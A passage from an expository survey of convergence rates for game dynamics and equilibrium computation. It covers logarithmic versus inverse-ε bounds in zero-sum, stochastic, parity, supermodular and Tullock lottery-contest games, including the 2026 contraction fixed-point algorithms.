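The second decoding method gives only an approximate KKT point. To get an exact one, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan use a lemma from the 2025 work on quadratics. By this lemma, for any quadratic p on a box, one can compute in polynomial time an ε > 0 such that every ε-KKT point can be converted into an exact KKT point in polynomial time.

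The coordinates of an ε-KKT point z fall into three groups: those with slope Fᵢ above ε, where zᵢ must be 0; those with slope below −ε, where zᵢ must be 1; and the rest, whose slopes are between −ε and ε. A linear program can then find a point that keeps the first group at 0 with nonnegative slopes and the second group at 1 with nonpositive slopes, and that minimizes the largest absolute slope in the third group. The program is linear because the slopes of a quadratic are linear functions of the point. The minimum is at most ε, because z itself satisfies all the constraints.

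The rounding argument for linear programs applies to this value. The value is a fraction with polynomially many digits, so it is either zero or at least 2^(−L), where L is polynomial in the input size and the same for every way of sorting the coordinates. If ε is below 2^(−L), the value must be zero. Every slope in the third group is then zero, and the solution is an exact KKT point.

Inverse-ε and logarithmic bounds therefore have very different consequences for these games. In a network coordination game with payoffs between 0 and 1, gradient descent finds an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. If players move only when they gain more than ε, the number of moves in best-response dynamics grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for gradient descent, and the pure ε-equilibrium it reaches is also a mixed one. But a method that found well-supported ε-equilibria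 in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε) could use an ε below 2^(−L), which takes only polynomially many digits to write. The lemma would then give exact equilibria, and every problem in CLS would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

Non-quadratic potentials can require far more precision. In their work on perfect equilibria, Anagnostides and colleagues construct three-player potential games in which an approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one unless ε is doubly exponentially small, such as 2^(−2ⁿ), where n grows with the size of the game. For this ε, log₂(1/ε) is 2ⁿ, so a method whose number of steps is proportional to log(1/ε) would take exponentially many steps to guarantee a profile close to an exact equilibrium.

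## Logarithmic bounds that hide another large number, 2012 to 2026

A logarithmic bound can be exponential in the input size even when ε is moderate. Such bounds usually have the form K · log(1/ε), where K depends on the game. A method with this bound takes polynomial time only if K is at most polynomial in the input size, and often it is not. For example, in a game with discounted payoffs, thirty binary digits of input can make K about a billion.

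### Condition numbers in zero-sum games

Gradient methods suit very large zero-sum games because each step takes little more computation than multiplying the payoff table by the current strategies. Their usual bound is inverse-ε. In 2012, Andrew Gilpin, Javier Peña and Tuomas Sandholm obtained a logarithmic bound by repeatedly restarting such a method.

From a starting point at distance d from the nearest equilibrium, the method needs about C · d/g steps to bring the duality gap down to g, where C depends on the scale of the payoffs. The gap in a zero-sum game is piecewise linear, so as one moves away from the equilibria it rises at some minimum rate δ > 0. A profile with gap g is therefore within a distance of g/δ of an equilibrium. Halving the gap from there takes at most about

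C · (g/δ)/(g/2) = 2C/δ

steps. This number is the same after every restart, so getting from a gap of g₀ to ε takes about

(2C/δ) · log₂(g₀/ε)

steps. The factor 1/δ acts as a condition number, which measures how far a small error in the payoffs can move the solution.

To see how large 1/δ can be, suppose the row player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 1 − 2⁻³⁰, and the column player has only one strategy. If the row player uses the worse strategy with probability p, the gap is 2⁻³⁰ · p. A gradient method with a step size of 1 changes p by about 2⁻³⁰ per step, so it takes about a billion steps to move from the worse strategy to the better one, which a best response would do in one step. Larger gradient steps would help here, but they would overshoot in a game that also has payoff differences of ordinary size.

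Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, note that such condition numbers can be exponential in the length of the game's description. They therefore use smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. An adversary chooses the game, and then random noise of magnitude σ changes the payoffs slightly. In this setting, Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that the number of steps for several gradient methods is polynomial in the dimensions of the game, log(1/ε) and 1/σ.

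In the example, adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both payoffs usually makes them differ by about a hundredth. The chance that they still differ by less than 2⁻³⁰ is about one in twenty million, so games with a huge condition number are rare even near the worst game.

This explains why gradient methods can be fast on games with noisy data, but it does not give a polynomial bound for every game. An equilibrium of the noisy game is only an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error that grows with σ. Adding noise on purpose would still give an inverse-ε bound, because reaching an error of ε in the original game would require a σ of about ε or less, and the bound contains the factor 1/σ.

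### Exponential convergence in potential games

Brian Swenson, Ryan Murray and Soummya Kar proved that continuous best-response dynamics converges exponentially fast in almost every potential game, from almost every starting point. This seems to conflict with the evidence that pure equilibria of potential games are hard to find.

The theorem bounds the distance to equilibrium at time s by C · e^(−s), where C depends on the game and the starting point. Once the best responses stop changing, the distance falls like e^(−s), just as the gap does in zero-sum games. If the last change happens at time s₀, then C is about e^(s₀), and reaching a distance of ε takes about

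s₀ + ln(1/ε)

units of time. Here the large number is added to the logarithm instead of multiplying it, but the theorem gives no polynomial limit on s₀.

The n-player games of Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues suggest how large s₀ could be. Discrete fictitious play takes a doubly exponential number of rounds in these games. If the continuous process takes a similar path, it still needs time of order 2ⁿ, even though its time is measured on a logarithmic scale.

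Restricting the theorem to "almost every" potential game does not exclude the hard games either. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of payoffs, so regular games, to which the theorem applies, lie arbitrarily close to every potential game. If a game's potential has whole-number values, changing each value by a random amount below 1/2 changes the difference between any two values by less than 1. A deviation that raised the original potential raised it by at least 1, so it still raises the new one. Every pure equilibrium of the new game is therefore an equilibrium of the original. The theorem applies to the new game with probability 1, but finding a pure equilibrium of the new game is at least as hard as finding one of the original.

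### Discount factors close to one

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In the version with perfect information, a token moves along the arrows of a graph. The token's position determines whether the next arrow is chosen by a maximiser, by a minimiser or at random. Each arrow has a payoff from the minimiser to the maximiser, and a payoff after t moves is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

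The value v(i) of a position is the total discounted payoff from there under optimal play. At the maximiser's positions it satisfies

v(i) = max [r(i, j) + γ · v(j)],

where the maximum is over all arrows from i to j and r(i, j) is the arrow's payoff. The minimiser's positions have a minimum instead, and chance positions an average. Value iteration starts with any estimates and repeatedly replaces them with the right-hand sides, so each update has the players choose best responses to the current estimates.

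If two sets of estimates differ by at most D at every position, each option's worth differs by at most γD, and so do the maxima, minima and averages. An update therefore multiplies the largest difference at any position by at most γ, and because γ is a fixed number below 1, the update is a contraction. Each update removes at least a fraction 1 − γ of the error, so about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) updates reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial size.

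| Discount factor | Updates that halve the error | Updates that reduce it by a factor of 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 264 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 2,759 |
| 1 − 2⁻³⁰ | 744 million | 30 billion |

The discount factor in the last row has only thirty binary digits.

Value iteration can be this slow. Suppose the maximiser chooses between an immediate payoff of 2²⁹, with nothing afterwards, and a position that pays 1 on every move forever. With γ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰, the endless payments are worth about 2³⁰, twice as much. Starting from estimates of zero, value iteration needs about 744 million updates before its estimate of the endless payments exceeds 2²⁹.

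Working with strategies instead of values avoids this. If both players' strategies are fixed, the values solve a system of linear equations. Strategy improvement changes one player's strategy where a better arrow exists, while the other player best-responds. Dell'Erba, Dumas and Schewe (2024) mention in *An Objective Improvement Approach to Solving Discounted Payoff Games* that improving both strategies at the same time can produce cycles. Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved a polynomial bound on the number of rounds of strategy improvement for any fixed γ, but this bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ).

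### Mean-payoff and parity games

Discount factors close to one arise naturally in mean-payoff games, where the maximiser wants the highest long-run average payoff per move. Without chance positions, optimal play ends in a cycle, so the value is the cycle's total payoff divided by its length. In a game with n positions and whole-number payoffs, different values are at least 1/n² apart. Zwick and Mike Paterson used this gap in 1996 to reduce mean-payoff games to discounted ones. If payoffs are at most W in absolute value, a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W) makes (1 − γ) times the discounted value close enough to the average to identify it. Since 1/(1 − γ) is then 4n³W, value iteration is only pseudo-polynomial.

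A parity game has a whole-number "colour" on each arrow instead of a payoff. The maximiser wins if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is even, and the minimiser wins if it is odd. Computer scientists use these games to check whether programs meet their specifications. Maat (2025), in *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness*, describes a reduction to mean-payoff games that replaces colour c with a payoff of (−n)ᶜ. On a cycle of at most n arrows, the payoffs on the arrows with the largest colour c all have the same sign and add up to at least nᶜ in absolute value. The other payoffs add up to at most (n − 1) · nᶜ⁻¹ in absolute value, which is less, so the average payoff is positive if the maximiser wins and negative if the minimiser wins.

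With forty positions and colours up to forty, the payoffs reach 40⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁴. The largest takes only 213 binary digits to write, but a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games could take exponential time on payoffs of this size. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017), avoided the large payoffs by working with the colours directly. Its algorithm takes about n^(log m + 6) time for n positions and m colours, while the best earlier bound was n^(O(√n)).

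For games with chance positions, even a pseudo-polynomial algorithm would be a breakthrough. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2016), in *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information*, point out that a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for all stochastic mean-payoff games would imply a polynomial one. Chance positions can produce tiny probabilities without any large numbers in the input. For instance, forty fair coin tosses all come up heads with probability 2⁻⁴⁰.

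In Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, the only random moves are coin tosses, and the maximiser tries to reach a target while the minimiser tries to avoid it. In 2009, Daniel Andersson and Miltersen proved that solving these games is polynomial-time equivalent to solving stochastic discounted or mean-payoff games with payoffs written in binary. A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would therefore give one for every perfect-information game covered so far in this section.

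### Finding the fixed point of a contraction

The correct values are the fixed point of the update, so one can search for them without applying the update billions of times. For a contraction f in one dimension, bisection works, because the fixed point lies to the right of x when f(x) > x and to the left when f(x) < x.

In d dimensions, f(x) gives much less information. Let x* be the fixed point, and suppose x is farthest from it in coordinate i, by a distance D. Since f shrinks distances, fᵢ(x) is within γD of x*ᵢ, so f moves coordinate i in the right direction. But it may move the other coordinates in the wrong direction, and we do not know which coordinate is farthest from its fixed-point value.

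Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis nevertheless showed in 2024 that about d² · log(1/ε) evaluations of f are enough to find a point that f moves by at most ε, and later reduced this to about d · log(1/ε). Neither bound includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), but choosing where to evaluate f took exponential time. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) credits Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first subexponential algorithm, which applies the paper's decomposition theorem and also gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games.

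Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reduced the time to quasi-polynomial in October. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and moves one of the two opposite faces inward in every coordinate, so that each side shrinks to 7/8 of its length. About 208 rounds shrink the cube by a factor of 2⁻⁴⁰. The expensive part is deciding which faces are safe to move. The algorithm solves smaller problems with half the coordinates, which identify the right face only when the fixed point is extremely close to one of them. It then combines many such weak answers by majority vote. The total time is at most

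(log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^(C · log² d)

for some constant C.

Around the same time, OpenAI released quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes to an unreleased internal model. These algorithms use the structure of the games, while Soleymani and Farina's algorithm works for any contraction.

### The polynomial-time algorithm of November 2026

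A search method from OpenAI removed the remaining quasi-polynomial factor. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) adapt this method in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. They prove that, for any f that never increases distances, the adapted method finds a point that f moves by at most 2^(−q) in time polynomial in d and q. If f is a contraction, a point that it moves by at most (1 − γ)ε is within ε of the fixed point. With γ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, q = 70 is therefore enough.

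The method resembles multiplicative weights. It assigns weights to a pool of "experts", each a combination of guesses about where the fixed point lies in a few coordinates. It repeatedly picks a point that minimises a weighted sum based on these guesses, and updates the weights using the directions in which f moves points. This choice of point ensures that the total weight never rises, whatever the directions are. If the search failed, the experts with correct guesses would gain so much weight that their combined weight would exceed the total, which is impossible.

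The number of steps this takes grows with the logarithm of the pool's size. The guesses come from a grid with a spacing of about (1 − γ)ε, so the pool is exponentially large, but its logarithm grows only about as fast as the number of digits of γ and ε. The algorithm groups experts that behave identically and counts them with formulas, so it never has to list them all.

Soleymani and Farina had already explained that a polynomial-time algorithm for contractions solves simple stochastic games in polynomial time and, through known reductions, also discounted, mean-payoff and parity games, with or without chance positions. Kalai's list of results from November includes such an algorithm. Shapley's original games, in which both players choose at the same time, can have irrational values, but one can now approximate these to within ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε).

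For games of realistic size, value iteration is still much faster. Lu and colleagues' bound on the number of evaluations grows like d⁶⁰, which is 10⁶⁰ for ten positions. Value iteration with γ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ takes 30 billion updates. Ignoring constant factors, their polynomial bound is smaller only when γ has about two hundred binary digits.

For games without chance positions, Lu and colleagues use the search inside an algorithm whose number of operations does not depend on γ or the payoffs. The algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what it guarantees against a best response. Each round halves the largest difference between the two players' guarantees. The number of halvings would normally grow with the number of digits, but the possible differences fall into clusters. If all payoffs are either 1 or 2¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, sums of a few payoffs are either small or enormous, with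 nothing in between. Lu and colleagues prove that there are only polynomially many clusters and that each spans polynomially many halvings. The difference must skip the empty ranges, so it reaches zero after polynomially many rounds. With k chance positions, the number of operations is N^(O(2ᵏ)), where N measures the size of the graph, so it is polynomial for any fixed k.

Another approach is to turn mean-payoff and parity games into linear programs, as Schewe did in *From Parity and Payoff Games to Linear Programming* (2009). A payoff w becomes a coefficient bʷ for some large base b, so a payoff with forty binary digits can become a number with more than a trillion digits. These long coefficients make the bound for the ellipsoid method exponential. The strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this exponential bound, but its operations involve exponentially long numbers, so this reduction alone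 does not give polynomial time.

### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, each player's strategies are ordered, and raising one's own strategy never becomes less attractive when others raise theirs. Examples include firms that match each other's advertising spending. If all players start at their lowest strategies, best responses only go up, so they reach a pure equilibrium. With n players and N strategies each, this takes at most n(N − 1) moves.

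Best-response dynamics can take 2(N − 1) moves to reach equilibrium when two firms each choose a level from 1 to N. This happens if the first firm does best one level above the second, or at level N if the second is already there, while the second does best by matching the first. If x and y are their levels, the payoffs could be −(x − min(y + 1, N))² and −(y − x)². Both firms start at level 1 and climb one level at a time until they reach the only equilibrium, where both choose level N.

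Each move in this climb gains exactly 1, so the firms need the same number of moves for every ε below 1. The bound has no log(1/ε) term, but it allows about two trillion moves when N = 2⁴⁰, a number that takes only forty binary digits to specify in the payoff formulas.

Binary search is much faster. Each round picks a middle level m for the first firm, then finds the second firm's best response and the first firm's best response to that. If this last level is above m, some equilibrium lies above m, and if it is below m, some equilibrium lies below, because best responses never fall when the other firm's level rises. For N = 2⁴⁰, about forty rounds are enough.

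In 2020, Kousha Etessami, Christos Papadimitriou, Aviad Rubinstein and Yannakakis studied such searches for more players. One can fix one player's strategy at the middle of its range, find an equilibrium among the others by the same method, and check whether the fixed player wants to move up or down. Each additional player multiplies the number of rounds by about log₂ N, so the number of rounds is polynomial in log N for a fixed number of players but exponential in the number of players. With ten players and N = 2⁴⁰, the search takes about 40⁹, or 3 × 10¹⁴, rounds, more than the 10¹³ moves that best responses could need.

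Best responses from the bottom always end at the lowest equilibrium, so they also solve a harder problem than the search does. Etessami and his co-authors proved that finding this equilibrium is NP-hard when the input is a circuit describing the game. Finding any one equilibrium is in both PPAD and PLS, and therefore in CLS.

They also reduced simple stochastic games to the same kind of search, since raising the estimated values in a stochastic game never lowers the updated ones. But this property alone is not enough for a polynomial-time algorithm that treats the update as a black box. Soleymani and Farina cite a 2026 result that finding a fixed point of an order-preserving map on a grid with N points per side can require (log N)^(Ω(log d)) evaluations in d dimensions, which is more than any polynomial in d and log N. Finding one for a contraction takes only about d · log(1/ε) evaluations,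 so discounting makes a polynomial-time search possible by shrinking distances, however slightly.

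## Best responses in lottery contests, 2023 and 2024: a proved logarithmic bound

Lottery contests between equal players have a logarithmic bound that, unlike many in the previous section, contains no other number that could be exponentially large. In 2023, Ghosh and Goldberg proved that if a random player moves at each step, best-response dynamics reaches an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps that grows like log(1/ε) and is almost proportional to the number of players. The result does not extend to players with very different costs, and it may not hold for every order of moves.

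### Efforts, shares and best responses

Gordon Tullock introduced contests with prize shares proportional to effort in 1980. Bitcoin mining is a modern example, because a miner's chance of earning the next reward is proportional to the computing power they pay for. If the prize is worth 1, player i's effort is xᵢ, a unit of it costs cᵢ, and the total effort is s, then player i's payoff is

xᵢ/s − cᵢxᵢ.

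Let S be the total effort of the other players. An effort of z earns z/(z + S) − cz, and the slope of this function is S/(z + S)² − c. The slope is zero when z + S = √(S/c), so the best response is

√(S/c) − S

as long as S is below 1/c. If the others already spend 1/c or more, the best response is to spend nothing.

In equilibrium with n identical players, each exerts effort (n − 1)/(n²c). The total cost of effort is (n − 1)/n of the prize, and each player's expected payoff is 1/n² of it. With ten players, the total cost is 90 percent of the prize and each player's expected payoff is one percent of it.

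If we measure effort in units that each cost as much as the prize is worth, c becomes 1 and a best response changes the total effort to √S. The rest of this section uses these units for equal players.

As the other players' total effort S increases, a player's best response √S − S rises until S reaches 1/4 and then falls. Lottery contests are therefore not supermodular, so the argument that best responses only go up does not apply.

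### Two equal players

With two players, S is the other player's effort, so the players alternately replace their effort by √x − x, where x is what the other is spending. Let z = √x, and let z′ be the square root of the new effort. Then z′² = z − z², or

z′ = √(z(1 − z)).

The equilibrium is z = 1/2, where both efforts are 1/4. The table shows what happens from z = 0.01.

| Moves | z | Effort z² | Distance of z from 1/2 |
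|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.0099 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.0896 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.2097 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 0.2482 | 0.0018 |
| 5 | 0.499997 | 0.249997 | 0.000003 |

When z is small, 1 − z is close to 1, so each move roughly takes the square root of z and halves the number of orders of magnitude by which z is too small. Near the equilibrium, where z = 1/2 − d for some small d, the next value is √(1/4 − d²), or about 1/2 − d². Each move therefore roughly squares the distance to equilibrium, which doubles the number of correct digits. The sixth move reduces the distance to about 10⁻¹¹ and the seventh to about 10⁻²².

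Ghosh and Goldberg prove that the number of moves is

log₂ log₂(1/ε) + log₂ log₂(1/γ),

up to an additive constant, where γ is the starting value of z if that is below 1/2. This is much better than a logarithmic bound. Going from an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁸⁰ takes only about one more move.

Convergence is this fast because the curve √x − x is flat at the equilibrium, x = 1/4. If one player is slightly away from the equilibrium, the other's best response is much closer to it.

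With three players, this coincidence disappears. In equilibrium the other two players spend 4/9 in total, and the slope of √S − S is −1/4 there. If they spend slightly too much, the best response is too low by a quarter of that amount. Suppose the players move in rotation, and let uₜ be the error in the effort chosen at move t. Close to the equilibrium,

uₜ ≈ −(uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)/4.

The solutions of this equation sometimes change sign, but on average they shrink by half with each move. This is the halving process from the introduction, and it takes about log₂(1/ε) moves.

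Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, proved that with n ≥ 3 equal players, even the best order of moves needs at least on the order of log(1/ε)/log n moves in the worst case. This closed the gap that Ghosh and Goldberg had left between an upper bound of order log(1/ε) and a lower bound of order log log(1/ε).

### The proof for three or more equal players

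If all players have the same chance of moving at each step, Ghosh and Goldberg prove that the dynamics reaches an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of steps of order

n · log(n/(εδ)) + log log(1/γ).

Here γ depends on the starting profile and is typically its smallest positive effort. For ten players, ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ and δ = 0.01, the first term is about 500, before the constant factor. The selection probabilities can also be unequal and change with the players' efforts, as long as they all stay below one half and every player except the last mover keeps at least a fixed minimum probability.

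The proof uses a best-response potential that Christian Ewerhart found in 2017. In the version of Ghosh and Goldberg, it is

f(x) = s³/3 − Σ xᵢxⱼ + constant,

where the sum is over all pairs of players. The slope of f in player i's effort is s² − S, which is zero when the total is √S, so a best response minimises f over that player's effort. The constant makes f zero at the equilibrium. If a best response changes the total effort from s to y, some algebra shows that f falls by

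(y − s)² · (2y + s)/3.

This is never negative, so the potential never rises, but it can fall very slowly when the total is small. If three players together spend one millionth, the next move lowers f by less than a billionth, while f is about 0.05. The proof therefore has to show that the total does not stay small for long.

It starts with a warm-up phase, which ends soon after everyone has moved at least once. A best response never exceeds 1/4, so after the warm-up every effort is at most 1/4. The total is also below 1, and at least two players have positive efforts. Waiting for everyone to move takes on the order of n · log(n/δ) steps. With ten players, 69 steps are enough with 99 percent probability. If everyone starts with an effort of 1, this wait is unavoidable, because no profile with an effort that high is close to an equilibrium.

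Next, Ghosh and Goldberg divide the possible totals into intervals: 1/4 to 1, 1/8 to 1/4, 1/32 to 1/8, 1/512 to 1/32 and so on. At most one player can contribute more than half of the current total, s. If any other player moves, the new total is at least √(s/2), which is at least one interval higher unless s is already in the top interval. If that player moves, the total falls by less than 14 percent, so it drops by at most one interval.

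The dominant player moves with probability below one half, so the total behaves like a random walk that tends to rise, and it is in the top interval much of the time. The intervals shrink so quickly that even a total of one billionth is only five intervals below the top, which is why the bound contains log log(1/γ).

Whenever the total is at least 1/4, the expected value of the potential after the next move is at most

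(1 − κ/n) · f,

where κ is a positive constant. After m such steps, the expected potential is at most e^(−κm/n)/2. If the expected value of a nonnegative quantity is at most ηδ, the quantity exceeds η with a probability of at most δ. This is why both the error and the probability of failure appear inside the logarithm.

A small potential also means that the players are near the equilibrium. For small ε, a potential of ε²/(18n) is enough for an ε-equilibrium in the relative sense. Reaching ε² instead of ε only doubles the log(1/ε) term.

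### Strong and plain convexity

The potential shrinks by a constant fraction, rather than, say, by an amount proportional to its square, because of how curved it is near its minimum. The earlier discussion of gradient descent showed that if a function's slope is g and changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step downhill can lower the function by at least g²/(2L). The guaranteed decrease therefore depends on how small the slope can be when the error is still e.

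A convex function never becomes steeper as one approaches its minimum. If the minimum is at distance D, the average slope on the way there is e/D, so the slope at the start is at least that. A step then removes at least

e²/(2LD²).

This is an amount proportional to the square of the error, so the number of steps grows like 1/ε.

A strongly convex function has a curvature of at least some m > 0 in every direction. On the way to the minimum, the slope decreases by at least m per unit of distance, so it reaches zero within a distance of g/m. The function can fall by at most the area of a triangle with height g and base g/m, so e is at most g²/(2m). A step then removes at least

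(m/L) · e,

a fixed fraction of the error, and the number of steps grows like log(1/ε).

The functions x² and x⁴ illustrate the difference. Suppose each step moves x downhill by one tenth of the slope. For x², every step reduces x by 20 percent. For x⁴, a step reduces x by only 0.4 percent at x = 0.1 and by 0.004 percent at x = 0.01, because the function is so flat near its minimum.

The potential of the lottery contest is strongly convex where the total effort is at least 1/2. Its curvature there is at least 1 in every direction, and at most 2 when only one player's effort changes. If the slope in player i's effort is gᵢ, that player's best response lowers f by at least gᵢ²/4. Averaging over n equally likely players gives g²/(4n), where g² is the sum of the gᵢ². Strong convexity implies that g² is at least 2f, so the expected decrease is at least

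f/(2n).

For ten players, this decrease is five percent per move, so about 540 moves reduce the expected potential from 1/2 to 2⁻⁴⁰. If we knew only that f was convex, the same calculation would give a decrease of f²/(4n) per move and a bound of about 44 trillion moves.

Below a total of 1/2, the potential may not be convex. With ten players and a total below 0.45, it curves downwards as everyone raises their effort together. For totals between 1/4 and the region covered by the calculation above, Ghosh and Goldberg argue directly that at least one player's best response would change the total by a substantial proportion. Their constant κ must cover these cases too, so it is only about two millionths. Their proof therefore guarantees much slower convergence than that calculation does, but κ does not depend on ε or the number of players.

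### Why the logarithm matters

In Ghosh and Goldberg's example, described in the introduction, the prize is worth 1/c units of effort and the allowed error is one unit. Each player keeps 1/(n²c) units in equilibrium, so an error of one unit is a relative error of about n²c. For ten players and c = 2⁻⁴⁰, that is about 10⁻¹⁰. A 1/ε bound would then allow about ten billion steps, while n · log₂(n/(εδ)), with δ = 0.01, is about 430.

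The formula (n − 1)/(n²c) gives this equilibrium immediately, so computing it does not require the dynamics. The theorem is more interesting as a statement about behaviour, because it shows that players who know nothing about equilibria and only react to the current total will soon be close to equilibrium.

Ghosh and Goldberg write that hard classes such as PLS and CLS "always have 1/ε pseudo-polynomial time convergence". This is true if each step lowers a potential between 0 and 1 by at least ε, because there can then be at most 1/ε steps. The definition of CLS measures error by this decrease in the potential.

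Under the relative error that Ghosh and Goldberg use for their own theorem, congestion games have no general bound polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. For ε = 1/2, such a bound would be polynomial in the size of the game alone, but Skopalik and Vöcking constructed congestion games with exponentially long sequences of approximate improvement moves. In a lottery contest between n equal players, each player's equilibrium payoff is 1/n² of the prize, so relative and additive errors differ only by a polynomial factor, but in a congestion game one player's cost can be exponentially larger than another's.

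The input to FLIP is a circuit that may output numbers of up to 2ᵏ. Local search may need about that many steps, but no number of this size appears in the input. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm for FLIP would therefore be polynomial, and we could use it to solve every problem in PLS in polynomial time. Ghosh and Goldberg's claim fits FLIP only if we divide the potential by 2ᵏ and treat ε = 2⁻ᵏ as part of the input.

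Ghosh (2024), in *Contests*, studies players who choose between several simultaneous contests, each of which divides a reward equally among everyone whose output passes a threshold. These games have an exact potential. In versions where best responses are easy to compute, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete and finding a mixed one is CLS-complete, but an approximate pure equilibrium can be found in pseudo-polynomial time.

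### Cycles between unequal players

Suppose that each unit of effort costs the first player 1 and the second player 1/10. The equilibrium efforts are then about 0.083 and 0.826. Ghosh and Goldberg show that best-response dynamics may never reach this equilibrium. In their example, a player whose opponent exerts zero effort responds with an effort of 0.00001.

| Player who moves | First player's effort | Second player's effort |
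|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.00001 |
| first | 0.00315 | 0.00001 |
| second | 0.00315 | 0.17439 |
| first | 0.24321 | 0.17439 |
| second | 0.24321 | 1.31631 |
| first | 0 | 1.31631 |
| second | 0 | 0.00001 |

The players outbid each other until the second spends more than 1, the value of the prize to the first. The first player then gives up, so the second has no reason to spend more than a token amount, and the cycle starts again.

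We can calculate how unequal the costs must be for this to happen. The first player's best response is never above 1/4. If the second player's cost is c, their best response to 1/4 is 1/(2√c) − 1/4, which reaches 1 when c = 4/25. Ghosh and Goldberg construct cycles when c is at most 4/25. Their simulations always converged when c was between 4/25 and 1, but nobody has proved that the dynamics must converge in that range.

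Cycles can occur even without an arbitrary response to zero effort. Ghosh gives an example in which both players always exert some effort. Each player's cost is proportional to their effort raised to the power 1.2, but the first player's cost is twenty times as high for the same effort. In suitable units, the first player alternates between efforts of 0.1058 and 0.1131, and the second between 1.3102 and 1.3468. When the first player's effort is high, the second raises theirs. The first then lowers their effort, the second does the same, and the first raises theirs again, which returns both players to their starting efforts after four moves.

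### Unfavourable orders of moves

The logarithmic bound also depends on the order in which players move. In simulations with ten equal players, Ghosh and Goldberg compared five rules for choosing the next mover. The number of steps was roughly proportional to log(1/ε) when they chose players at random, in rotation, or according to who could gain the most.

Two other rules were much slower. One chooses the first player on a fixed list who can gain more than ε, and the other chooses the player with the smallest gain above ε. For these rules, the number of steps seemed to grow somewhere between (log(1/ε))⁵ and (1/ε)^(1/5). The first is still a logarithmic bound in the sense used here, but the second is an inverse-ε bound.

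The two expressions are hard to distinguish by simulation. Near ε = 10⁻¹¹, close to the value of 10⁻¹⁰ that Ghosh and Goldberg used when varying other parameters, both grow by the same percentage when ε shrinks by one percent. The difference becomes obvious only at much smaller values of ε.

Ghosh later proved that best responses converge in any order in which every player keeps getting turns. The proof gives no convergence rate for the worst order, so best-response dynamics between equal players may still need a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε in some orders.

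### Convex costs

In many contests, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Ghosh extended the logarithmic bound to equal players with any convex cost function, under some technical conditions. These contests have no general formula for a best response, and the proof does not use Ewerhart's potential.

Instead, Ghosh follows each player's deviation from the equilibrium effort. After an initial phase, a move replaces the mover's deviation by

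−β · (sum of the other players' deviations),

where β is between 0 and 1/2 and can change from move to move. In the three-player example above, β is about 1/4. To measure progress, Ghosh adds up the positive deviations, separately adds up the sizes of the negative ones, and takes the larger total. A move never increases this number, because it compensates for at most half of the others' combined deviation.

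The measure may stay the same for a while, though. Suppose one of a hundred players is too high by 1, another is too low by 1, and everyone else is exactly right. The deviations cancel, so a move by any of the other 98 players changes nothing, and it takes fifty random moves on average for one of the two to get a turn. Even then, the measure stays at 1 until the other has moved too.

Partly for this reason, the bound for random moves has a factor of n² · log n where the bound for linear costs has n. Ghosh's simulations suggest that the true number of steps is closer to proportional to n. More strongly curved costs can speed up convergence because they keep best responses closer to the equilibrium effort, and in an extreme case each player needs to move only once.

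### Gradual best responses

Unequal players do converge to the equilibrium if everyone adjusts gradually. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) study the continuous best-response dynamics from the section on fictitious play, in which all players move towards their best responses simultaneously. Let V be the sum of what each player could gain by switching to their best response. The paper proves that V falls at least as fast as e^(−t) once two players have positive efforts. The process therefore reaches an additive ε-equilibrium after about ln(V₀/ε) units of time, where V₀ is the initial V. This time bound is tight up to a constant factor, because V falls exactly like e^(−2t) when two equal players with linear costs start with the same effort.

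This holds for any mixture of convex costs, including the pair that produced the cycle above, but the players must adjust at the same relative rate. If one can pause while the other moves, the continuous process can reproduce alternating best responses, including their cycles.

As with fictitious play, logarithmic time in a continuous process does not guarantee a logarithmic number of steps for a computer. If all n players move a fraction η of the way to their best responses at once, they may all react to the same shortage of effort and overshoot. Elkind and colleagues show that with equal players and linear costs, the process can cycle whenever η is above 4/n. For example, if the equilibrium effort is 1 and η = 6/n, everyone can alternate between efforts of about 0.10 and 1.40. Very unequal costs also require small steps.

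To obtain an algorithm, Elkind and colleagues require every player to spend at least a small amount x_min. With a suitable step size, the number of steps is then at most of order

(n/x_min³) · log(V₀/ε),

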